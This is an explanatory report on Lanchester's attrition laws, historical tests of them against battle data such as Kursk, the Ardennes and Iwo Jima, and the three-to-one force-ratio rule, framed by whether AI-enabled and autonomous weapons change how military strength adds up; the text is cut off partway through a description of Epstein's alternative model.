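# Does AI change how military strength adds up? Lanchester's laws, force ratios and autonomous weapons

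## What do Lanchester's laws say about numbers and fighting strength?

Lanchester's laws are simple mathematical models of how two forces wear each other down in battle. They relate each force's size and the quality of its soldiers and weapons to its losses, and so to who wins. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published them at the start of the First World War.

Suppose a force of 1,000 soldiers fights a force of 500 with the same training and the same rifles. The larger force is twice as strong under Lanchester's linear law and four times as strong under the square law. Under a third model, the logarithmic law, the extra 500 soldiers bring no advantage in the exchange of losses. Which law applies depends on how the two sides fight, and mostly on whether many soldiers can attack one. The question matters again because autonomous weapons could change how many weapons an army can afford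 and how those weapons find their targets.

Attrition is the loss of people, vehicles or weapons to enemy action over time. Aggregation of strength is the way the fighting value of many units combines into that of the whole force. The force ratio is the size of one side's force divided by the other's, in a battle or a theatre of war. The effectiveness coefficient is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, and it represents quality in these models. The exponent on numbers, n, is the power to which force size is raised when calculating strength. It is 1 in the linear law and 2 in the square law.

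Autonomy is a weapon's ability to navigate, find or engage targets without continuous human control. A swarm is many uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones flown by separate pilots are not a swarm. AI-enabled targeting is the use of AI to find, identify and prioritise targets and to match weapons to them. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it attacks, so an army uses it up like ammunition.

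### Where the laws come from

Lanchester worked on cars and aircraft and wanted to know how air fleets would fight. He published his argument in the journal *Engineering* on 2 October 1914 and again in his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). J. V. Chase, an American naval officer, had already worked out equations for battleship fights in a 1902 staff paper, but it stayed classified until 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) credits Chase with the naval version. Another American officer, Bradley Fiske, published the main idea in 1905 as a step-by-step calculation.

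In Russia, M. Osipov reached the square law in a series of articles in 1915. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm translated them as *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1995). The translators could not identify Osipov or find a first name, but they concluded from the articles that the work was independent of Lanchester's. Unlike Lanchester, Osipov collected data on 38 battles from 1805 to 1905 and checked the formula against them.

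### The linear law: duels and unaimed fire

Lanchester began with sword fighting, in which each man fights the man in front of him. A general who sends twice as many men to one stretch of the line gets hardly any more of them into action there, because the extra men wait behind the front rank. If the fighters are equally good, each side is equally likely to win a duel. Both sides then lose men at about the same rate, whatever their totals, so a force that kills 500 enemies loses about 500 of its own.

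Artillery fire at an unseen enemy leads to the same result by a different route. Suppose two forces of size x and y shell each other's positions without seeing individual targets. Let a be the effectiveness of one unit on the x side and b the effectiveness of one unit on the y side. The losses per unit of time are then:

dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and the minus sign marks a loss. The first equation includes the enemy's number, y, because more guns fire more shells. It also includes the force's own number, x, because a shell hits more people in a crowded wood than in a nearly empty one.

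To see who wins, divide the first equation by the second. The product x·y cancels, which leaves dx/dy = b/a, or a·dx = b·dy. Adding up these small changes over the whole battle (integration, in other words) shows that the quantity

a·x − b·y

stays constant from the first shot to the last. If it is positive at the start, the x side must win, because x cannot reach zero while the quantity stays above zero. Strength is therefore effectiveness times numbers. With equal quality, 1,000 against 800 leaves 200 survivors.

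*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) separates the two cases into a first linear law for ancient combat and a second for indirect fire. This makes sense because the equations with x·y do not quite fit one-on-one fighting, as Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2016) point out in *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search*. In a set of duels, the number of fights going on at any moment depends only on the size of the smaller force, and researchers who studied fighting ants rewrote the equations that way. Under the rewritten equations, the battle runs at a different speed but ends with the same number of survivors. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the general condition that the linear law follows whenever the ratio between the two sides' loss rates does not depend on how large the forces are.

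### The square law: aimed fire

Rifles remove the queue behind the front rank. Every soldier within range can shoot at any enemy within range, and several can shoot at the same one. Each side's losses now depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Division gives dx/dy = b·y/(a·x), and rearranging gives a·x·dx = b·y·dy. Integration turns x·dx into x²/2 and y·dy into y²/2, so after doubling both sides the constant quantity is

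a·x² − b·y²

and strength is effectiveness times the square of numbers. The square appears because numbers help a force in two ways. Doubling a force doubles the fire it sends out, and it also halves the share of enemy fire that falls on each of its members.

Osipov showed the process with arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 riflemen fight 800, and each rifleman puts 0.04 of an enemy out of action per unit of time. In the first unit, the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side loses 40. That leaves 968 against 760, and the next losses are 30 and 39. After five units, about 859 face 615. The larger side's advantage has grown from 1.25:1 to 1.4:1 because each loss on the weaker side also reduces the fire on the stronger side. If the fight continues until the smaller force is gone, the larger one has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 men left, three times as many as under the linear law.

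The two laws differ more sharply when one side divides its force. In Lanchester's example, 1,000 "Blue" soldiers fight 1,000 "Red" soldiers of the same quality, who arrive in two groups of 500, one after the other. Under the square law, Blue has about 866 men left after the first fight and about 707 after the second, so it destroys an army of its own size and loses only about 293 men. Under the linear law, Blue would lose 500 men to each group and have nobody left, the same result as if Red had fought all at once.

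Lanchester thought Admiral Nelson had understood this at Trafalgar in 1805. Nelson's plan before the battle was for 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. In a straight fight the square law gives 1,600 against 2,116, and Nelson loses. The plan was instead to send 32 ships against the rear 23 of the enemy line while eight ships kept the front half busy. In the main fight that makes 1,024 against 529, or nearly two to one. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, adds in the smaller fight at the front and gets 1,088 for the British and 1,058 for their enemies, so good tactics had turned a clear disadvantage into roughly even odds overall. (Fewer ships took part in the actual battle than Nelson had expected.)

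### Why quality counts for less under the square law

If one machine-gunner does as much damage as sixteen riflemen in the same time, Lanchester's square law implies that it takes 250 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, since 250² × 16 = 1,000². Dividing 1,000 by sixteen gives only about 63, but a smaller force also takes more fire per man. When 1,000 riflemen face 250 gunners, they can aim four rifles at each gunner, so a gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would in a force of 1,000. With sixteen times the firepower, each gunner therefore does four times as much damage as a rifleman before being hit.

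This holds only if the riflemen can see the gunners. If they fire at long range into the general area, a gunner doesn't attract extra bullets and is worth close to sixteen riflemen. Lanchester drew the odd conclusion that a larger force facing a deadlier weapon has to get closer. If 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen at long range, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner they hit, so the gunners win with strength to spare. But if the riflemen charge to close range, where each man can pick a target, and lose half their number on the way, the remaining 600 should win, because they have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against 100² × 16 = 160,000.

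So the exponent depends on how a battle is fought, and the same rifles and machine guns produce a linear law at one range and a square law at another. A large force of modest quality benefits from a fight in which everyone can shoot at everyone, while a small, skilled force benefits from cover and distance, or from a string of small engagements.

### One formula for all three laws

All of these models belong to one family. MacKay gives a general form that the analyst Jerome Bracken proposed:

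dx/dt = −b·y^p·x^q

dy/dt = −a·x^p·y^q

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses grow with the enemy's numbers, and q measures how strongly they grow with its own. Dividing and rearranging as before gives a·x^(p−q)·dx = b·y^(p−q)·dy. Integration raises each power by one, so the constant quantity is a·x^n − b·y^n, with

n = 1 + p − q

Aimed fire (p = 1, q = 0) gives n = 2, and unaimed fire (p = 1, q = 1) gives n = 1.

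The remaining simple case is p = 0 and q = 1, where a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. Then n = 0, and integration gives the logarithmic law, in which a·log x − b·log y stays constant. According to Pincombe and colleagues, this law came from the results of tank trials, not from a theory of how soldiers shoot. Each side loses a fixed percentage of its force per unit of time, set only by the enemy's quality. If 1,000 soldiers meet 500 of equal quality, the smaller force will be down to 250 when the larger is down to 500. The larger force has then lost twice as many soldiers and still outnumbers the smaller one two to one.

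Lanchester counted two forces as equally strong if their losses leave the force ratio unchanged, as when 500 men with better rifles lose 100 while 1,000 men lose 200. In the general form, this happens when a·x^n = b·y^n. A side outnumbered k to 1 therefore needs k^n times its opponent's effectiveness per unit to be equally strong. The table gives this multiple for the three laws and for an exponent of 3/2, which Osipov found fit his 38 battles better than 2.

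| | Logarithmic law (n = 0) | Linear law (n = 1) | Osipov's exponent (n = 3/2) | Square law (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality needed when outnumbered 2 to 1 | 1× | 2× | 2.8× | 4× |
| Quality needed when outnumbered 3 to 1 | 1× | 3× | 5.2× | 9× |
| Quality needed when outnumbered 10 to 1 | 1× | 10× | 32× | 100× |
| Survivors, 1,000 against 800 | no finish | 200 | 433 | 600 |
| Survivors, 1,000 against 500 and then 500 | no finish | 0 | 441 | 707 |

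A small, advanced force outnumbered ten to one needs weapons ten times as good if the exponent is one, or a hundred times as good if it is two. A tenfold advantage is conceivable for some weapons, but a hundredfold advantage would be very hard to reach by improving weapons one at a time, and it is usually better to change how the force fights. In MacKay's example, a force with three times the quality and half the numbers loses under the square law, because 2² is more than 3. But if it can split the enemy into two equal parts and fight them one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

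The two sides can also have different exponents. In Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, hidden guerrillas aim at visible regular soldiers, while the regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Slavík and Švígler (2026) show in *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* that the exponent is then 2 for the regulars' numbers and 1 for the guerrillas', so a regular army that doubles in size can match four times as many guerrillas. The regulars still start at a disadvantage because most of their shells hit nobody.

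### Adding up unlike units

Real forces mix good weapons with poor ones. If enemy fire falls evenly on all units, the strength of a mixed force is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. A common shortcut instead counts each tank as, say, 30 soldiers, adds the tanks to the infantry on that basis, and squares the total. MacKay explains that this is wrong because it squares quality as well as numbers, while the square law squares only numbers.

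The error can be large. A force with 100 units of effectiveness 1 and 100 units of effectiveness 9 has an average effectiveness of 5, so its strength is 5 × 200² = 200,000, equal to that of about 447 of the weaker units. The shortcut treats the force as 1,000 weak units, which gives a strength of 1,000,000, five times too much. Lanchester's third method adds the square roots of the individual strengths and squares the sum, which gives 160,000. MacKay, following an earlier article by the analyst John Lepingwell, rejects that method as well. Anyone who compares a mixed force of cheap drones and a few expensive aircraft with an enemy force will face the same problem.

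### What the equations leave out

The square law depends on several assumptions. Every unit must be within range of every enemy unit and know where it is. Soldiers must spread their fire evenly, and only over living enemies. If they have to search for targets, the exponent can fall towards 1. In the model of Pincombe and colleagues, a thinly spread force whose members see only a small part of the battlefield follows something very close to the linear law. The effectiveness coefficients must also stay constant, which rules out fatigue, ammunition shortages and learning during the battle.

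The equations also leave out terrain. In them, neither side retreats, digs in or gives up ground to gain time, and no reinforcements arrive. Lanchester knew about much of this. He wrote that the law did not cover a small force that was hidden or dug in, and he thought that putting morale and training into an equation was like judging a wine by its weight. He expected the law to fit best at sea and in the air, where there are no trenches and every shot has a definite target. But Horwood, MacKay and Price, in a 2014 article in *Air Power Review*, used data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow a square law.

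Assuming that battles continue until one side is wiped out exaggerates the difference between the laws more than any other assumption, and battles rarely go that far. Among 107 historical battles, Fowler found only eight in which either side ended with less than 60% of its original strength, and Osipov put the usual breaking point at about 20% casualties. If 1,000 men fight 800 and the smaller side gives up after losing 20%, or 160 men, the larger side loses about 123 men under the square law, 160 under the linear law and 200 under the logarithmic law. Better leadership or terrain could easily hide differences of this size, so it is hard to tell from the casualties of any one battle which law applied.

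### The three things AI could change

Suppose a government spends a fixed sum M on weapons that cost c each, and each weapon has effectiveness e. It can buy M/c of them. If they all fight together, their combined strength is

e × (M/c)^n

AI could change a weapon's effectiveness (e), its cost (c) or the exponent (n), with quite different results. Better aim or resistance to jamming raises e, and doubling e doubles strength under every law. A cheaper weapon, perhaps one that needs no crew or trained pilot, lowers c. Halving c buys twice as many weapons for the same money, which multiplies strength by 2^n. That is a factor of four under the square law and two under the linear law, with no gain under the logarithmic law.

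Changing the exponent n would require AI to change who can attack whom, for instance by giving every weapon a known target instead of an area to fire at, or by letting many weapons converge on one enemy without getting in each other's way. If n rose from 1 to 2, a force of 1,000 facing 500 of equal quality would go from twice the enemy's strength to four times without adding any weapons, and the whole benefit would go to the larger side.

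People who argue that AI will make numbers decisive may mean any of these changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, an army that buys ten times as many drones because each costs a tenth as much has changed c, but n may be unchanged.

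## Does combat data support any of these laws?

No law fits the records of land battles well. Several studies that compare many battles estimate an exponent below 1 for troop numbers, which means that extra soldiers add less strength than even the linear law implies. Other methods give higher values. Analysts of the Battle of Kursk in 1943 have found reasons to favour each of the three laws. Data from air battles don't support the square law either.

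Most of the tests use the loss ratio, which is one side's losses divided by the other's. Dividing the general equations gives, for any short period:

(losses of x) / (losses of y) = (b/a) × (x/y)^(1−n)

If a side doubles its numbers relative to the enemy, its relative losses halve under the square law, stay the same under the linear law and double under the logarithmic law. An analyst can therefore plot loss ratios against force ratios and calculate n from the slope. But loss ratios also depend on b/a, the relative quality of the two sides, which differs from battle to battle and which nobody recorded.

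### Osipov's 38 battles

Osipov tried to deal with this problem by adding up many battles, hoping that differences in morale, leadership and terrain would cancel out. His list leaves out sieges and wars against irregular forces. The larger armies lost a total of 603,000 killed and wounded, and the smaller ones 692,000. If both sides' troops were equally good, the square law would predict 495,000 losses for the larger armies. The linear law would predict 692,000, because it implies equal losses on both sides. The actual figure is roughly halfway between the two, and close to the 599,000 predicted by Osipov's 3/2 law.

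The square law did much better in the fifteen smallest battles, with armies of roughly 75,000 or fewer. It predicts 120,000 losses for the larger sides, which lost 121,000, while the 3/2 law predicts 147,000. Osipov thought that longer firing ranges and more intermittent fighting explained the difference. Another plausible reason is that a smaller share of a very large army can reach the enemy at any one time.

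This assumes that the larger and smaller armies were equally good on average. They may not have been, because a general with better troops can risk fighting outnumbered. If the larger armies were worse, the true exponent would be higher than 3/2.

### Why Iwo Jima is weak evidence for the square law

In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel published an apparent confirmation of the square law, based on the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in early 1945. He knew how many American troops were in action each day. For the Japanese, he knew only that they started with 21,500 troops and had almost none left at the end. Engel used the square law to estimate the Japanese numbers for the days between, calculated the American losses that should follow, and judged by eye that the result matched the record.

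Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the exercise by computer and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative value is worse than that. The square law scored 0.994, the logarithmic law 0.941 and the linear law 0.903. But a wide range of other exponents also scored above 0.99. There are no daily Japanese figures to check against, so any curve for Japanese strength is acceptable as long as it starts at 21,500 and ends near zero.

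The scores are also high because Stymfal compared total American troop numbers instead of daily losses. The total started at 54,000, rose to about 66,000 as reinforcements landed, and ended at about 52,000. Every model was given the 19,000 reinforcements, so it matched much of the rise without any fitting. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, also found a close fit with revised data, which is unsurprising if so many curves fit.

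Iwo Jima also fit Lanchester's assumptions unusually well. The Japanese garrison fought almost to the last man, neither side switched between attack and defence, and the fighting was continuous. Even a convincing result there might not apply to a battle in which one side can withdraw.

### Evidence for the logarithmic law

Other early studies suggested the opposite. H. K. Weiss found that losses in the largest battles of the American Civil War tended to follow the logarithmic law. Peterson (1967), in *On the "Logarithmic Law" of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat*, applied the same law to Second World War fights in north-west Europe in which one tank faced several. The first kill in a fight seemed to follow the logarithmic law, but the second came closer to the square law. There were too few cases to judge later kills.

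One possible explanation is that before the first shot neither side knows exactly where the other is, so a larger group of tanks mainly offers more targets. Once a tank has fired, the enemy knows where it is and several tanks can shoot back. If that is right, better information can change the exponent within a single fight.

In D. Willard's 1962 study of land battles from 1618 to 1905, most estimates of n were around 0.5. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, repeated the calculation for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Most of them lasted only two or three days, so Fain expected a better fit than in long battles with many quiet periods, but n was much the same, at about 0.4. Taken literally, an exponent below 1 means that each soldier becomes more deadly as his own side shrinks, which Willard thought should unsettle military theorists.

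The exact figure deserves little weight, because the force ratio accounted for only about 7% of the variation in Fain's loss ratios, and Fain wrote that no straight line fitted the points very well. When Fain replaced headcounts with estimates of combat power that allowed for weapons, terrain, weather and sometimes morale, the exponent rose to about 1.5, though the fit was still poor. The estimated exponent therefore depends heavily on what an analyst counts as strength.

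Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, used two of Robert Helmbold's collections of land battles, both larger than Fain's, with 92 battles in one and 83 in the other. In this report's notation, they found n to be about 0.7 for the 92 battles and 0.3 for the 83. Combining both collections with data from the Battle of Britain gave about 0.5, halfway between the linear and logarithmic laws. At that value, a force outnumbered ten to one would need about three times its opponent's quality to be equally strong. The combined R² was 0.65, far higher than Fain's, but the quantity they predicted already contained the force ratio, so part of the agreement was automatic.

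Helmbold had explained the same pattern differently. He kept the square law and let the effectiveness coefficients change with the force ratio, so each soldier in the larger force does less damage. With only the numbers at the start and end of each battle, the two explanations fit equally well. Hartley and Kruse admitted that their data were too coarse to settle the form of the equations. This is a serious limitation for anyone asking what AI changes, because we can't use these records to distinguish a low exponent from a drop in effectiveness per unit.

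### Daily records from the Ardennes and Kursk

Researchers hoped that daily figures for both sides would show whether combat data supports any of the laws. A database of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the last big German offensive in the west, became available in 1989. One on the southern part of the Battle of Kursk, between Germany and the Soviet Union, followed in 1996. Both count soldiers, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery.

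Jerome Bracken (1995) took data from ten days of the Ardennes campaign, combined soldiers and weapons into a single weighted strength for each side, and searched for the best-fitting exponents. He found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In Fricker's best-fitting model, a side's losses depended on its own numbers, not the enemy's, as in the logarithmic law.

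Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained why careful analysts could disagree so much about one campaign. Many combinations of exponents fit the data almost equally well, so changing the method or data can greatly change which combination fits best. None fits well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, give that study's R² values as about 0.3 for the Ardennes with weighted strengths, less than 0.1 with soldiers alone, and about 0.1 for Kursk with either measure. Lucas and Turkes concluded that the choice among the three laws makes no difference, because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result.

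The fit to the Kursk data improved when Lucas and John Dinges counted only the units fighting on each day. The linear law then had an R² of 0.622, the logarithmic law 0.535 and the square law 0.289. The linear law's result is probably the best fit that any of Lanchester's own laws has had to two-sided data from a land battle.

Pincombe and colleagues studied the same battle but firmly favored the logarithmic law instead. They found that daily loss ratios rose with daily force ratios, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law requires the loss ratio to fall as the force ratio rises, and the linear law requires the two to be unrelated.

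Their most interesting finding concerns ammunition. When they multiplied the tonnage of German small-arms ammunition fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers, the product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. That is what the linear law for unaimed fire would lead one to expect, if ammunition stands for the number of shooters. But from the fourth day of the battle onwards, the amount the Germans fired had nothing to do with how many German soldiers were in the fight. Soviet losses followed the amount of fire, and headcount was a bad measure of fire. (It may be a better measure for one-way attack drones, since each drone launched is also a shot.)

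### Why the laws are hard to test

A general who expects a hard fight sends more troops, and if he is right, his losses are also high. His losses will then correlate with his own numbers, as the logarithmic law predicts, even if the enemy's strength caused both. The enemy makes similar calculations, so the two sides' numbers also rise and fall together. At Kursk the correlation between them was 0.6, so Pincombe and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two sides' numbers with ordinary regression.

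L. R. Speight had suggested that this kind of planning produces false support for the logarithmic law. Pincombe and colleagues agreed that commanders balance their forces but doubted that the balancing explained their result, partly because they had used ratios to reduce the problem. Their argument isn't decisive, because the ratios come from the same planned numbers and nobody can rerun the battle with a force size chosen at random.

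Army rolls also include many people who are not fighting. The Dupuy Institute, a research organisation that collects data on past wars, notes that the average soldier in a company of 200 is about seven times as exposed to enemy fire as one in an army group of 100,000. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001), the thesis that preceded the article with Lucas, shows how much this matters by counting the troops in three ways. For each count, the table gives the numbers for 5 July, the first day of heavy fighting, and the law that Dinges thought the correlations over the whole battle suggested.

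| Units included | German soldiers | Soviet soldiers | Larger side | Law suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 301,341 | 507,698 | Soviet, 1.7 to 1 | Square |
| Units in contact with the enemy | 262,055 | 181,474 | German, 1.4 to 1 | Logarithmic |
| Units actually fighting | 247,866 | 84,783 | German, 2.9 to 1 | Linear |

Depending on the counting method, the Soviet side was much larger or much smaller than its opponent on the same day, and each method pointed to a different law. Dinges found that the models fitted considerably better when only fighting units were counted, but most historical records don't allow that distinction.

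Finally, the effectiveness coefficients change during a battle. Lucas and Dinges split Kursk into four phases: German attacks on prepared defences, German attacks on hasty defences, German defence against the counterattack, and German withdrawal. With separate coefficients for each phase, the R² of all three laws rose to about 0.8. Using the average losses in each phase also gave about 0.8, so once the type of fighting was known, troop numbers added almost nothing to the fit.

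Hartley and Helmbold found that a square law with constant coefficients didn't fit American casualties in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Treating the campaign as three separate battles worked better. Even on Iwo Jima, Stymfal's estimate of the rate at which each Japanese soldier caused American losses varied widely from day to day.

### Do the equations fail for land combat?

In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, Christopher Lawrence, the institute's director, lists nine tests of the laws since 1975, from Fain's to the work of Lucas and Dinges. The institute says it developed the data used in all of them. By his count, none of the tests established the square law, and none really established the linear law. He adds that no test on real combat data has ever shown that the equations apply to ground combat, although armies built them into their models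 in the late 1960s and early 1970s without rigorous testing.

The Dupuy Institute also compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991. The relationship between force ratios and loss ratios hardly changed, although Lanchester had argued that modern weapons made numbers count for more. The comparison is a limited test of his argument, because he mainly contrasted guns with swords, and armies already had muskets in 1600.

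People who defend the equations can reply that totals for whole armies cannot test a law about units in contact. Willard pointed out that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, some closer to one law and some to another. The better fit for fighting units at Kursk supports this reply, as do some of Fain's results, though Fain called them very tentative. In attacks on fortified positions, the attackers' losses fitted the square law better and the defenders' losses fitted the linear law. This matches Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, with dug-in defenders in place of the guerrillas. But the pattern reversed for less solid defences, and Fain's short engagements as a whole fitted the laws no better than Willard's longer battles did.

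Lawrence is right that nobody should predict an army's losses by putting its total headcount into the square law, which is how armies have mostly used the equations. But his nine tests do not show that the law is wrong for ten tanks that can all see and hit the same target. To test that, researchers need to know who could shoot at whom, and the old records rarely include that information.

### Air battles, ants and computer games

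Air combat should be a cleaner test because both sides record flights and losses. Analysts including Ian Johnson and Niall MacKay have fitted Lanchester models to the Battle of Britain. The data for that battle in Hartley and Kruse gave an exponent of about 0.5, close to the figure for land battles and consistent with what Horwood and colleagues found for other air campaigns. A likely reason is that a fighter pilot has to find an enemy aircraft and get behind it, so at any moment most of the aircraft in the sky are not shooting.

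In animal experiments, researchers set the numbers on each side, which avoids the problem of commanders choosing their own. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested whether open ground favours numbers and broken ground favours individual strength. They first used a computer game to pit a few strong soldiers against many weak ones, and the strong soldiers did better on complex terrain. They then put a fixed number of Australian meat ants against increasing numbers of weaker Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in arenas with obstacles than in open ones.

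This is good evidence that the value of numbers depends on how many fighters can reach one opponent. It doesn't give an exponent for human armies, because ants must touch their enemies to hurt them. Soldiers with rifles or missiles can concentrate fire from a distance, and obstacles affect their fire in other ways, such as by hiding the target.

### Do newer models predict better?

Recent studies mostly fit the old battles more closely by making the model more flexible. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (Das, 2019) attributes tank losses to both tanks and artillery and gets a better fit by treating each day as a separate small battle. But if the coefficients change each day, the model can fit one day's losses very well and still be little help in predicting the next day's. New methods also keep changing which model fits best. As Das recounts, Wiper, Pettit and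 Young applied Bayesian statistics to the Ardennes data in 2000 and preferred logarithmic and mixed models to Bracken's linear one.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real test of prediction because it forecasts each day's strength from earlier days only, at both Kursk and Iwo Jima. Its model borrows its mathematics from physics. For Soviet losses at Kursk, the model's R² was between 0.24 and 0.37, while the square law's was negative every time. For German losses, the model's R² reached 0.98, while the square law did far worse than using the average as the prediction.

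But the new model outperforms the others without using the enemy's numbers. It estimates a side's loss rate from that side's own recent strength and assumes that rate will continue. In its simplest form, it predicts that an army will lose the same percentage of its strength tomorrow as it lost today, which is the logarithmic law with a rate that the analyst keeps updating. That forecast may be useful to a staff officer, but a government cannot use it to estimate what it would gain by doubling its forces. The errors are also large compared with daily losses. The average error for the Soviet side was 0.7% to 0.9% of total strength, while by Dinges's figures Soviet combat units lost only about 2% of their soldiers on a typical day.

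Fain describes an earlier study of Korean War battles whose model matched casualties to within 1% to 13%, but the study calculated killing rates in a way that forced the model to agree with the record at the start and end of each battle. A harder test is to apply the coefficients and exponents from one battle to another. Turker Turkes found that the values Bracken and Fricker had estimated for the Ardennes did not fit Kursk.

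## How well do force ratios predict who wins?

Force ratios predict the winner of a battle poorly. In the largest collections of modern land battles, attackers won a little over 60% of the time, and knowing which side was larger makes a prediction only slightly more accurate than always picking the attacker. Very large advantages matter, but most battles take place at ratios where terrain, preparation and skill can easily outweigh numbers.

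An army can also lose more people than its enemy and still take the ground, so the loss ratios that Lanchester's laws predict do not determine who wins. *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (Helmbold and Khan, 1986), a study for the U.S. Army, examined battles from 1600 to 1973. Across all 601 battles, the attackers won 61% but lost more people than the defenders in about half.

### Where the three-to-one rule comes from

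Many soldiers learn that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. U.S. Army planning tables list minimum force ratios of 3:1 against a prepared or fortified position and 2.5:1 against a hasty defence. The Army describes these ratios as historical, but the Dupuy Institute found no clear historical source for them.

The rule was in use before Lanchester published his laws in October 1914, though some writers trace it to him. According to Charles Kupchan's *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989), British planners used it that April in a study of a possible attack on the British Isles.

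The 3:1 rule is an estimate of the defender's advantage that analysts put into Lanchester's equations, not a result that follows from them. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, explains that a square-law model breaks even at 3:1 only if the analyst assumes that each defender kills at nine times the rate of each attacker. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds random variation to the square law and finds that the rule works only for some values of relative effectiveness and tolerated losses.

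Davis thinks it is roughly right under narrow conditions. The two armies must be equally competent, and one must make a frontal attack on prepared positions in good defensive terrain. Strength must also be measured by a score based mainly on tanks and other major equipment, not by headcount.

Analysts disagree about what should happen at 3:1. In the U.S. Army's version, each side has an even chance of winning. In a 1992 version from RAND, an American research organisation, both sides lose the same percentage of their force. In a 1958 Army manual, losses are inversely proportional to combat power. If 3,000 soldiers attack 1,000, the attackers lose three times as many people as the defenders in RAND's version and a third as many in the manual's.

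The Dupuy Institute tested RAND's version of the rule on 98 engagements with force ratios between 2.5:1 and 3.5:1. The two sides' percentage losses were within a factor of two of each other in only 19 engagements. In 71, the attacker's percentage loss was less than half the defender's. The rule did better for attacks by armies using Soviet doctrine, where losses were within a factor of two in eight of 14 cases, compared with 11 of the other 84.

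### Local ratios and theatre ratios

An attacker who needs 3:1 at the point of attack does not need an army three times as large, because he can choose where to concentrate it. Suppose an attacker has 1,500 units in a theatre and the defender has 1,000. The attacker keeps a quarter in reserve and the defender a third. The defender spreads the rest evenly along the front, so 100 units hold the 15% of the front that is attacked. The attacker sends 600 units there and leaves 525 to face the defender's other 567.

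Under Davis's assumption that each defender kills at nine times the rate of each attacker, the 100 defenders destroy nine units in the time that the 600 attackers destroy six. The attacker loses 1.5 times as many units as the defender but started with 1.5 times as many, so both armies shrink by the same percentage. The theatre as a whole therefore breaks even at 1.5:1, although the 3:1 rule still holds in every sector.

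Davis estimates that an attacker needs a theatre-wide force ratio of about 1.2:1 to 2.1:1 to break even, depending on the size of the reserves, the width of the main attack and whether the defender expects it. The attacker needs more if the battle lasts long enough for the defender to move troops to the threatened sectors. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no prepared positions, the attacker needs only about 0.8:1, so a smaller army can break even by concentrating its forces.

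### The dispute over NATO's defences

This distinction mattered in the 1980s, when Western analysts argued over whether NATO could stop an invasion by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Estimates of the Pact's advantage in central Europe ran from about 1.5:1 to 2.2:1. These ratios are well below 3:1 but close to the range in which Davis's result depends on the details.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not defeat NATO quickly, using the 3:1 rule to judge whether NATO had enough forces. He measured strength in armoured division equivalents, which compare each division's weapons with those of a standard American armoured division. In 1988 the defence analyst Joshua Epstein responded by citing nine battles in which attackers had broken through with less than a 3:1 advantage.

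Mearsheimer replied that Epstein had used incorrect data and ignored surprise and troop quality. He recalculated the nine ratios with a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, and found that the attackers' advantage was above 3:1 in seven battles and close to it in the other two. Epstein objected that Mearsheimer had never explained how to adjust a force's score for quality, or which battles counted as tests. Dupuy joined the debate in 1989 to defend his research, which Epstein had relied on and Mearsheimer had questioned, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016). The journal *International Security* then closed the debate.

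Kupchan thought Mearsheimer had shown that the nine battles did not clearly refute the rule. But by switching to Dupuy's formula, Mearsheimer had also conceded that weapon scores alone were not enough. Applying the 3:1 rule to Dupuy's scores also counts the defender's position twice, because the formula already credits the defender for terrain and fortifications. Two sides with equal scores should therefore be evenly matched. The new ratios show that the attackers had much more strength than Dupuy's standard required, which isn't evidence that they needed 3:1.

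Epstein also proposed a replacement for Lanchester's equations, mainly because they don't let a losing side retreat. In his model, the defender gives ground when daily losses pass a threshold, and the attacker presses harder or eases off according to his own losses. The attacker loses a fixed number of units, E, for each defending unit he destroys. If x attackers lose a share r of their force in a day, then:

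attackers lost = r·x

defenders lost = r·x/E

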